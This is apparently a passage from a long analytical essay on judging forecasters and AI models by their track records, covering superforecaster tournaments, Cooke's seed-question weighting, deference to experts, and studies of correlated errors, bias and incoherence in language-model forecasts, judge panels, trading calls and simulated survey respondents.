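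In IARPA's second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019, researchers on one team estimated each volunteer's skill from the first 80 questions of 2018 and used it to predict accuracy on the remaining 108. Average past accuracy, together with test scores, education and how active each person was, explained 34% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. When the researchers adjusted past accuracy for how hard each question was and how early each person had answered, the figure rose to 57%. In 2019, when the forecasters were paid online workers and the researchers estimated skill from 200 questions, the figures were 41% and 53%.

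After about 20 questions, past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than intelligence tests and other personal measures did. So forecasting skill exists, and a moderate number of questions can reveal it. But the two seasons had different participants, so each season shows stability only over a few months and on similar geopolitical questions.

Someone who picks a forecaster for a new subject has to make two allowances, one for luck and one for the change of subject. Let *R* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, and let *r* be the correlation between skill on the old subject and skill on the new one. A forecaster whose score is *z* standard deviations better than average can then be expected to be

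*r*√*R* × *z*

standard deviations better than average on the new subject. Suppose *R* and *r* are both 0.5. A forecaster in the top 2%, about two standard deviations ahead, would then be expected to be only 0.7 ahead on the new subject, which is better than about 76% of the others. Even this says nothing about errors that all the forecasters share.

### Other subjects and longer horizons

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested the same 169 superforecasters and subject experts on several subjects related to threats to humanity. Some questions would resolve within a few years, and others were about the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

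Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which luck could explain. But their errors differed by subject:

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of four AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
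| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In all three rows, the superforecasters expected less technical progress than the experts did. This made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. A person who knew only the two groups' overall scores could not have told which group was more accurate on either subject.

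The mix of questions also favoured forecasts of little change. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Scores on such questions are poor evidence of which forecasters would recognise a large change in advance.

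The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions, which covered a few years, and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Readers therefore can't settle the disagreement over those risks by following the most accurate participants. Those participants may also be better at long-term questions, but nobody can check that yet. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

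EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

### Seed questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model" is the most direct attempt to use a record to improve estimates that can't be scored before a decision is due. An analyst asks experts about the quantities the decision depends on, and about "seed" quantities from the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then weights each expert's other answers according to how they did on the seed questions.

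Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the scoring. For each quantity, an expert gives five values, with a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. These values divide the range into six intervals. If the expert is right about the uncertainty, the truth should fall in them with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05).

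Let *s*ᵢ be the fraction of the *N* seed questions on which the truth fell in interval *i*. The analyst calculates

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and finds the probability that an expert with the right probabilities would get a result at least this large by chance. This probability, which comes from a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom, is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.

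With ten seed questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's 5%-to-95% range about once. If it never does, and the counts in the six intervals are 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0, the score is 0.82. If it does so four times, with counts of 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, the score is 0.26. If it does so six times, with counts of 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the score is 0.01. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but he finds that experts on the same panel often differ that much.

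An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher when the five values are close together. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a chosen cut-off. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of thousands. If the first expert above has an information score of 1 and the last has 2, the first gets about 98% of the weight, even without a cut-off. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

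Cooke scores an expert's answers as a set because averaging scores for single questions can hide poor calibration. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. A score for the whole set can show that something is wrong if all 100 land heads. But Cooke's test assumes that the seed questions are independent, so an expert who makes one mistake that affects them all may look badly overconfident. With a correlation of 0.1, ten seed questions contain about as much evidence as five independent ones.

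Cooke compares performance weights with equal weights in 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts and 693 seed questions. Performance weights gave better statistical accuracy in 45 studies, more information in 56 and a better combined score in 53. These comparisons use the same seed questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weights.

Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke and colleagues did this in 2021, when the collection had 49 studies. If performance weights and equal weights were equivalent, the chance of a difference as large as the one they found would be about 2 in 10 million. In a separate test, Cooke shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel 1,000 times to see whether luck could explain the differences between them. He concludes that in most panels some experts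 really are better than others, though in a fifth to a quarter of the studies there may be no lasting differences between experts.

The cross-validation shows that experts who do well on some seed questions do well on others. The dispute is whether this carries over to the questions of interest. Cooke has to split the seed questions because, he notes, the quantities of interest can rarely be observed within the time frame of a study. Both halves come from the same period and the same kind of data, so an error that affects only the questions of interest, such as a wrong assumption about the distant future, appears in neither half. One of the 58 studies, labelled "GDP2300", used 11 seed questions. Knowledge of recent economic data might show which economists understand their own uncertainty, but not whose assumptions about the next three centuries are right.

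The Hybrid Forecasting Competition included a rough version of this test, with real forecasts that researchers could score later. Participants took a true-or-false quiz on current affairs and stated their confidence in each answer. Those whose confidence better matched their quiz results did not consistently make more accurate forecasts. The quiz was much simpler than Cooke's method and measured general political knowledge, so this is only weak evidence against using seed questions drawn carefully from an expert's own field.

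Performance weights also can't remove an error that the whole panel shares. In the study labelled "Spain", they raised the statistical accuracy of the five experts' combined estimate from 0.000012 with equal weights to 0.000036, but the estimate was still far too confident.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress also shared a large error. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

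Many of the forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of its members about two of the tests below, FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematical problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
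| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The error was even larger in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%.

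Two mistakes explain these misses. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to its earlier trend. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. He also failed to see that, on the curve that test scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would lower the forecast for almost any test of AI ability, so a dozen such forecasts provide much less evidence about the forecaster's skill than a dozen independent ones would.

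The four AI results in the 2022 tournament show how much assumptions about independence matter when comparing two groups. Superforecasters gave the results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, while experts gave 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%. If both groups thought the results were independent, the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about 3 in 100,000 and the experts about 2 in 1,000, so the outcome would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If both groups instead thought that progress fast enough for the least likely result, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, would also produce the other three, their joint probabilities would be 2.3% and 8.6%. The outcome would then favour the experts by a factor of less than four. The tournament asked only for separate probabilities, so we can't tell which calculation is closer to what the groups believed.

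Other forecasts of AI progress were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a test of AI research skills. It was too low for a test of simple computer tasks (60% against an actual 72.6%) and for a cybersecurity test (by 20 percentage points). Todd, forecasting in August 2025 for a date a year later, expected less from AI on FrontierMath than the survey's median.

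Forecasters have underestimated some aspects of AI but not others. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of an earlier tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In Todd's comparison, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and his own forecast of the AI industry's revenue may prove too high.

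Superforecasters were even the most optimistic group about AI progress in one area, forecasting itself. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes each group's median date for AI beating a benchmark score set by superforecasters: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on that test. The superforecasters came closest on the subject they knew best, though they too seem to have expected slower progress than occurred.

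The superforecasters had earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, where it often helps to start by assuming that little will change. A user in 2025 could have noticed that AI was a different subject and that AI experts disagreed with the superforecasters. But always preferring the subject experts would have worsened the user's forecasts of hydrogen costs and carbon capture.

### The track record argument

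Some philosophers argue that once you recognise an expert as more reliable than you, you should adopt the expert's view and set your own reasons aside. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces this argument to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski and examines whether it applies to AI systems.

Suppose an expert answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70%, with "yes" and "no" equally common and your errors independent of the expert's. You will disagree on 34% of the questions, with the expert right on 27% of the full set and you right on 7%. If you always follow the expert, you will be right 90% of the time. If you instead follow your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, that falls to 80%. To do better than the expert, you would need a way to recognise the disagreements in which you are right, and on this argument, someone less reliable than the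 expert has no such way.

This is a strong argument about which answer to choose, but many decisions need a probability. When you and the expert agree, the answer is right about 95% of the time, and when you disagree, the expert is right only 79% of the time. Suppose an investment earns 15 if the answer is "yes" and loses 85 if it is "no", so it is worthwhile only if the probability of "yes" is above 85%. If you invest whenever the expert says "yes", you gain an average of 5 each time the expert says it. Investing only when you also think the answer is "yes" raises that average to 6.9. Your own view therefore helps you decide whether to invest, even though you should never overrule the expert's answer with it.

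Waiting until you agree with the expert helps only if you have evidence that the expert lacks. If the expert had taken account of everything you know, they would be right 90% of the time whether or not you agreed, and waiting would only make you miss good investments. For intermediate cases, the philosopher Adam Elga suggests adopting the probability that the expert would give after learning your evidence. If the expert is a person or a language model, you can often describe the evidence and ask again.

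Lange argues for keeping your own evidence and treating an AI system's answer as one strong reason among others. Under his proposal, you normally defer, but you hold back or reconsider in four cases:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
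- You have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks the last of these is easy to miss with AI. Because a system has done so well in the past, users may assume that its output already reflects their reasons, and the output may come with no explanation that would show otherwise. He also worries that people who always defer will lose the skills they need to notice a failure.

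The first and third cases both applied to superforecasters' estimates of AI progress. But Lange's conditions only determine when to stop deferring completely, not how far to move or in which direction. The user also has to recognise the exceptions. Someone who thinks they have noticed something the expert missed may be wrong, and then the track record argument applies fully.

Users can test their departures from an expert's estimates the way they test the expert. Each time they depart from an estimate, they can write down the expert's probability, their own and the reason for the difference, then score both probabilities once the outcome is known. If the two typically differ by 10 percentage points, a gap of 0.02 in the Brier score is convincing evidence that one is more accurate only after about 100 independent cases. If all the departures rest on one idea, such as a belief that AI progress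 will continue to speed up, the user will need far more than 100 cases and may never have enough.

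## When the expert is a trained model

A language model learns by predicting the next word at each point in a passage. It gives a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to lower the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. −ln *q* is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the best average score by matching how often each word follows a passage of that kind.

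The score rewards the model for matching what people write, which may differ from what is true. If 70% of the texts that raise a certain question go on to give a popular wrong answer, the best-scoring probability for that wrong answer is 70%. The model can also write out a number, such as "about 70%", which is separate from the probability it gives to a word. The written number is text too, so this stage of training rewards the model for writing numbers like those people write in such places.

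### What later training does to the probabilities

Companies then train the model further to give helpful and correct answers. Suppose this training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "yes" is right 70% of the time for some kind of question. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time averages 0.58, and one that always answers "yes" averages 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100%, as scoring by absolute distance does for a human forecaster. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were close to calibrated before the later training and much less so after it.

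Some recent methods have the model give a confidence along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the confidence. This is the rule Othman and Sandholm found for an expert whose advice a company follows. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving that answer with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49. Without the reward for being right, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

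Trainers can reward a model for accurate confidence only on questions whose answers they can check. The model may learn to state accurate confidence on exam questions and still be overconfident about next year's elections.

### Calibration and accuracy on forecasting questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers. The models received each question and its background description.

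| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.149 | not reported |
| Average estimate minus frequency of "yes" | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not reported |

All three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average. They may have been worse at forecasting than the table suggests, because some questions had resolved as early as 2019 and the answers could have been in the models' training data. On 27% of the questions, all three were both very confident and right.

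These models are now old, and newer systems do much better. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (July 2025) found that the best models seemed to beat the human crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but were still well behind superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, with Brier scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for Grok 4.20 Preview, tested a year later. The superforecasters were ahead by 0.017, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

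The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. AI had already matched them in May on questions that a program generates from economic and other data, where looking up past frequencies quickly helps. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

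Contests on Metaculus support the same conclusion. De Neufville reports that AI programs held five of the top ten places in its summer cup in August 2026. According to Wilson, the two teams finished almost level in the summer contest between professionals and AI programs, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual program.

There is less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of question. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before November 2026, and that the AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position to see what follows from each choice. In the real world, only one of the conditions comes about.

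AI forecasters have also shared people's tendency to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Asking people to check the AI's estimate would not have revealed the mistake, because they were making it too.

### What a residual correlation of 0.77 shows

Spiro also measured how similar the three models' errors were, by subtracting the outcome from each estimate and correlating the differences. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

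But these are correlations between residuals, which contain chance as well as error. If two forecasters both gave the best possible probability for every question, their residuals would be identical and have a correlation of 1, even though neither had made an error.

To separate the two, let *V* be the variance of the part due to chance, which is the same for everyone. Suppose each forecaster's errors have variance *S*, and the errors of two forecasters have correlation *r*. Their residuals then have correlation

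(*V* + *rS*)/(*V* + *S*).

For coin tosses, *V* is 0.25. If two forecasters are each wrong by 10 percentage points, in independent directions, then *S* is 0.01 and *r* is 0, but their residuals still have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of *r*. The variance of the models' residuals averages about 0.162 after each model's average lean towards "yes" is removed. Chance accounts for at most about 0.084 of this, because the crowd's Brier score of 0.084 also includes the crowd's own errors. If the models' errors were independent, the correlation between their residuals would be at most 0.084/0.162, or about 0.52. The observed correlation of 0.77 is well above this, so the models share errors. The estimate of *r* is about 0.5 if chance accounts for the full 0.084 and about 0.7 if it accounts for half of that.

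The correlation between the three models affects how much someone gains by consulting all of them. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three would reduce error as much as averaging 1.2 independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, it would reduce error as much as averaging 1.5.

The estimate assumes that the models had no information about the outcomes beyond what the crowd had, which is false if their training data included some of the answers. The test may also have caused some of the shared error. Metaculus forecasters could follow the news on a question, and if all three models lacked the same news, their errors would have been correlated.

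Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions, and is hard to reconcile with them. If chance accounted for 0.05 of each person's Brier score, two people with independent errors would have a residual correlation of 0.2 only if they scored about 0.25, which anyone can do by always saying 50%. A fair comparison would use the residuals of individual Metaculus members on the same 568 questions.

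### Nine judges worth about two

Developers often ask several language models to judge a piece of work and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

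The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.391. By the same formula that gives the effective number of questions, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items and simulated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had made their mistakes independently:

| Task | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
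|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but a user would need to know the right answers to identify that judge.

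Ambiguous pairs explain little of the average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' mistakes. When people are almost evenly split on a pair of sentences, the "correct" answer is close to a coin toss, and nine judges who all prefer the other answer look as if they had made the same mistake. Kohli tested how much this matters by shuffling each judge's mistakes among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. The judges also leaned toward "contradiction", which made up about half of their answers when all nine were wrong but was correct for only 16.5% of the pairs.

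Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

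Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favours people because the answer most people gave is counted as correct, so a mistake that most people make cannot count against them. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random from the pooled answers to each item, which leaves out the habits of individual people.

Users are most likely to be misled when all the judges agree. The panel was unanimous on 319 of the sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe too little disagreement as a warning sign that users can look for before they know any answers. If twenty independent advisers each have a 90% chance of being right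 on every question, at least two will disagree with the rest on about 61% of questions. Advisers of similar accuracy who disagree much less often probably share errors, unless most of the questions are very easy for some or all of them.

Adding weaker models to a panel can also make it worse. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI programs finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals, while the ten best programs were almost level with them.

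### A common lean across questions

A model's errors can also be in the same direction on many questions. In Spiro's test, GPT-4o's estimates were 11.8 percentage points too high on average. This bias accounts for only about 0.014 (0.118²) of its Brier score of 0.183. But someone who used its estimates to predict how many of 100 such events would happen would expect about 12 too many.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) studied a lean shared by AI models in decisions about shares. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily Buy or Sell calls on 24 large US-listed companies, most of them in technology. A Buy counted as right if the price was higher 20 trading days later, and a Sell if it was lower.

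The models usually predicted that prices would rise. Sells made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. When all three made a call on the same company on the same day, all three calls were Buys about 96% of the time. The models also tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time, and Zhang calculates that independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

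Three models that all output Buy will be right or wrong together, so the 0.96 correlation does not by itself show that they made a shared error. If every share had a 60% chance of rising, three forecasters who estimated that chance perfectly would all say Buy every day, and their results would have a correlation of 1.

In calm markets, nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's calls were Buys. 53.2% of shares rose over the following 20 days, but only 48.1% of Claude's calls and 49.7% of Gemini's were right. Accuracy was higher, at 61.9%, on the days when all three models recommended Buy. Since the data cover only about eight separate 20-day periods, gaps of this size could be luck. The clearest sign of a fixed lean is that Claude kept issuing Buy calls every month, even when the market was falling. Zhang proves that as a lean shared by the models grows stronger, the accuracy of a unanimous Buy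 approaches the proportion of shares that rise anyway, so in the limit the agreement adds no information.

### Why the calls and the portfolio scored differently

Zhang also tracked two ways of combining the models. The first, a rule based on game theory, gave only Buy calls. The second bought when the first gave a Buy call, sold part of its holding when DeepSeek gave a Sell call, and held at most five purchases of any company at a time. Zhang scored every source twice, once by averaging the results of its calls and once by tracking a hypothetical investment based on them. In the table, a market exposure of 1.5 means that returns tend to move 1.5% when the Nasdaq-100, an index of large technology and other companies, moves 1%.

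| | Claude | Buy-only rule | Buy-and-sell rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return per call after 20 days | +1.83% | +8.06% | +5.76% |
| Market exposure, averaged over calls | 1.61 | 1.99 | 0.69 |
| Market exposure of the invested money | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Total purchases | $54.2 million | $57.5 million | $36.0 million |
| Profit or loss | −$6.30 million | −$2.37 million | +$4.99 million |

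The buy-only rule's purchases gained 8% on average in their first 20 days, yet its portfolio lost money. A call's score covers only those 20 days, but the rule never sold, so the portfolio still held every purchase when the index fell by about 20% between early October and late November. The rule had also bought some stocks repeatedly, including NVIDIA 19 times, and NVIDIA's shares fell by 47% in those weeks.

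The two methods also give different estimates of how risky the buy-and-sell rule was. Scoring by calls treats every Sell as a bet that the price will fall. Such bets gain when the market drops, so they offset most of the market exposure of the Buys, leaving an average exposure of 0.69. But in the portfolio, a Sell only reduced an existing holding, and the money still invested was as exposed to the market as the other portfolios were. A user who relied on the scores for individual calls would have expected to lose less than half as much in a crash as the invested money stood to lose.

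The 125 scored calls also don't provide 125 separate tests of the buy-and-sell rule. The rule made $5.24 million on two chipmakers, Micron and AMD, and lost $0.24 million on its other holdings combined. When Zhang kept the timing and size of the purchases but replaced the companies at random, only 1% of the random portfolios did as well. However, Zhang had developed the rule on the same data. For purchases made after the rule was final, 28% of the random portfolios did at least as well.

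Limiting the size of each holding improved results regardless of which source chose the shares. In a simulation that spent $500,000 on every Buy recommendation from Claude and never sold, the portfolio lost $63.9 million. With at most five open purchases per company, and a sale on every Sell recommendation from DeepSeek, it gained $1.5 million. The limits stopped the system from repeating the same bet hundreds of times, but they did not make Claude's recommendations more accurate.

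### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model's separate estimates may contradict one another even if they are accurate. Training on text scores one passage at a time, so it does not directly reward a model for consistent answers to related questions in separate conversations.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions in fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They divided a share's next-day return into four ranges and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise", although the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone able to bet at these odds could bet on the first two events and against the third. If each winning bet pays out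 a third of a unit, the profit is 0.011 units whatever happens.

The researchers measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This equals the smallest adjustment that would make all the probabilities fit together, measured by the largest change to any one of them. The average was 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2.

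The models' Brier scores, by contrast, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. If returns followed a normal distribution, someone who repeated the long-run frequencies would score about 0.205. Daily returns are so hard to predict that no model could do much better than this, and the Brier scores barely reflect the hundredfold difference in coherence, though the more coherent models tended to score slightly better.

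Questions about combinations of events increased incoherence. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares and added questions such as whether both would fall sharply, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average for one share. Adding questions can never lower this measure of incoherence, because it gives the bettor more bets to choose from. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were related. Incoherence was higher in the closely related sets, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days.

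Incoherence also rose as much as tenfold when the user added an irrelevant remark, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Asking about all fourteen combinations of ranges at once removed nearly all of the incoherence, which suggests one way to repair such estimates.

This test doesn't need outcomes, so it can be used on questions that nobody will score for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. But passing the test doesn't prove that a model is accurate, because a model that was certain every share price would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

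### Simulated people with the wrong combinations of answers

Companies have begun to use models in place of survey respondents, which requires the models to give realistic combinations of answers. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. They compared its estimates with thousands of Americans' answers to 20 questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

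Telling Jev one of a person's answers often improved its prediction of another. For example, it predicted people's views on company profits better once it knew whether they thought the economic system was fair. But it overestimated the link between the two answers. Wu and Xiao measured such links by the odds ratio, which is 1 when two answers are unrelated and further from 1 when the link is stronger. The odds ratio was 6.7 in the survey and 9.9 in Jev's estimates. Jev's predictions also improved for two questions about race relations and public education in 2050, but it underestimated that link, with an odds ratio of 2.6 compared with 7.5 in the survey.

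The extra information sometimes made predictions worse. Jev predicted that 16% of men who said traditional values described them well would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did.

The researchers then had Jev build up complete sets of answers, using each answer it generated to predict the next. In one test, it started with whether a person owned investments, then went on to credit-card debt and car loans. This reduced the overall error in the combinations to 13.5%, from 15.3% when the two debts were predicted separately. But only 16.1% of the simulated people had both debts, compared with 28.0% of real people. A lender who used the simulation to estimate how many people had both would have undercounted them by more than two-fifths.

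Jev's estimates also depended on the order of the questions. Generating the answer about car loans before the one about credit-card debt moved 8.8% of the simulated population to a different combination of answers. In a test with questions about race, the two orders differed by 11.9%. A user can detect part of the error without any survey data, because if two sets of estimates differ by 8.8%, at least one must differ from the truth by 4.4% or more.

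These results show that better predictions of single answers can coexist with large errors in the combinations. Wu and Xiao tested only one version of one model and chose their questions partly for convenience, so we can't infer how common such distortions are.

### One model in many decisions

A human expert advises a limited number of people. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, whereas anyone can ask an AI forecaster a question immediately. An error in a widely used model will therefore affect far more decisions than one person's error could.

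Asking a model the same question again doesn't remove the incoherence in its estimates. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions, and averaging the answers made the estimates only slightly more coherent.

The lender in the earlier example faces a 10% chance of bankruptcy because its expert may have made a wrong assumption about local employers. If 100 such lenders each have their own expert, and the experts make this mistake independently, ten lenders will go bankrupt on average. If they all use the same model, there is a 10% chance that nearly all of them will fail together, like the mortgage tranches exposed to a single recession. Each lender's own risk is 10% in both cases, so a lender checking its own decisions would not notice the difference, but the depositors and regulators who have to deal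 with the failures would.

Human experts are not fully independent either, because they read the same news, learn from one another and may now consult the same models. Spiro looked for signs of the models' influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's estimates moved towards the models' estimates, but no more than expected from a crowd moving towards the right answers. The study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus members are practised forecasters who may be less likely than most people to copy a model.

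A widely used model has one advantage over a human expert in that it quickly builds up a long record. It took only a few hundred scored questions to find that GPT-4o's estimates were about 12 points too high on average, and anyone who knows this can lower its estimates on similar questions. But a correction learned from Metaculus questions may be wrong for loans or share prices, and a new version of the model may need a different correction.

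## Asking for and scoring estimates of several questions together

A company planning for a change of majority in the Senate can ask an expert for the probability of that change, instead of sixteen separate probabilities, and score the answer. If a payoff depends on a quantity, such as how many loans default, the expert can estimate that quantity. The score then applies to the estimate that the decision uses.

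Scoring estimates of several questions together can expose a mistake that scores on single questions don't reveal. In the earlier bet on A, B and C, the expert had better Brier scores than you on every yes-or-no question but accepted a bet that lost 0.26 on average. Suppose the bet comes up repeatedly, and A, B and C are true as often as you expect. The expert's payoff estimates average 1.50, but the actual payoffs average −0.26. After about 175 bets, this gap would be twice its standard deviation and unlikely to be due to luck. Sorting the bets by the expert's estimate would expose the mistake sooner, because the estimate is 0.3 in 56% of cases, and the bet loses 3 in every one of them.

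Adding up profits and losses is a much slower test. The payoffs vary so much that it would take about 11,000 bets to distinguish an average loss of 0.26 from bad luck.
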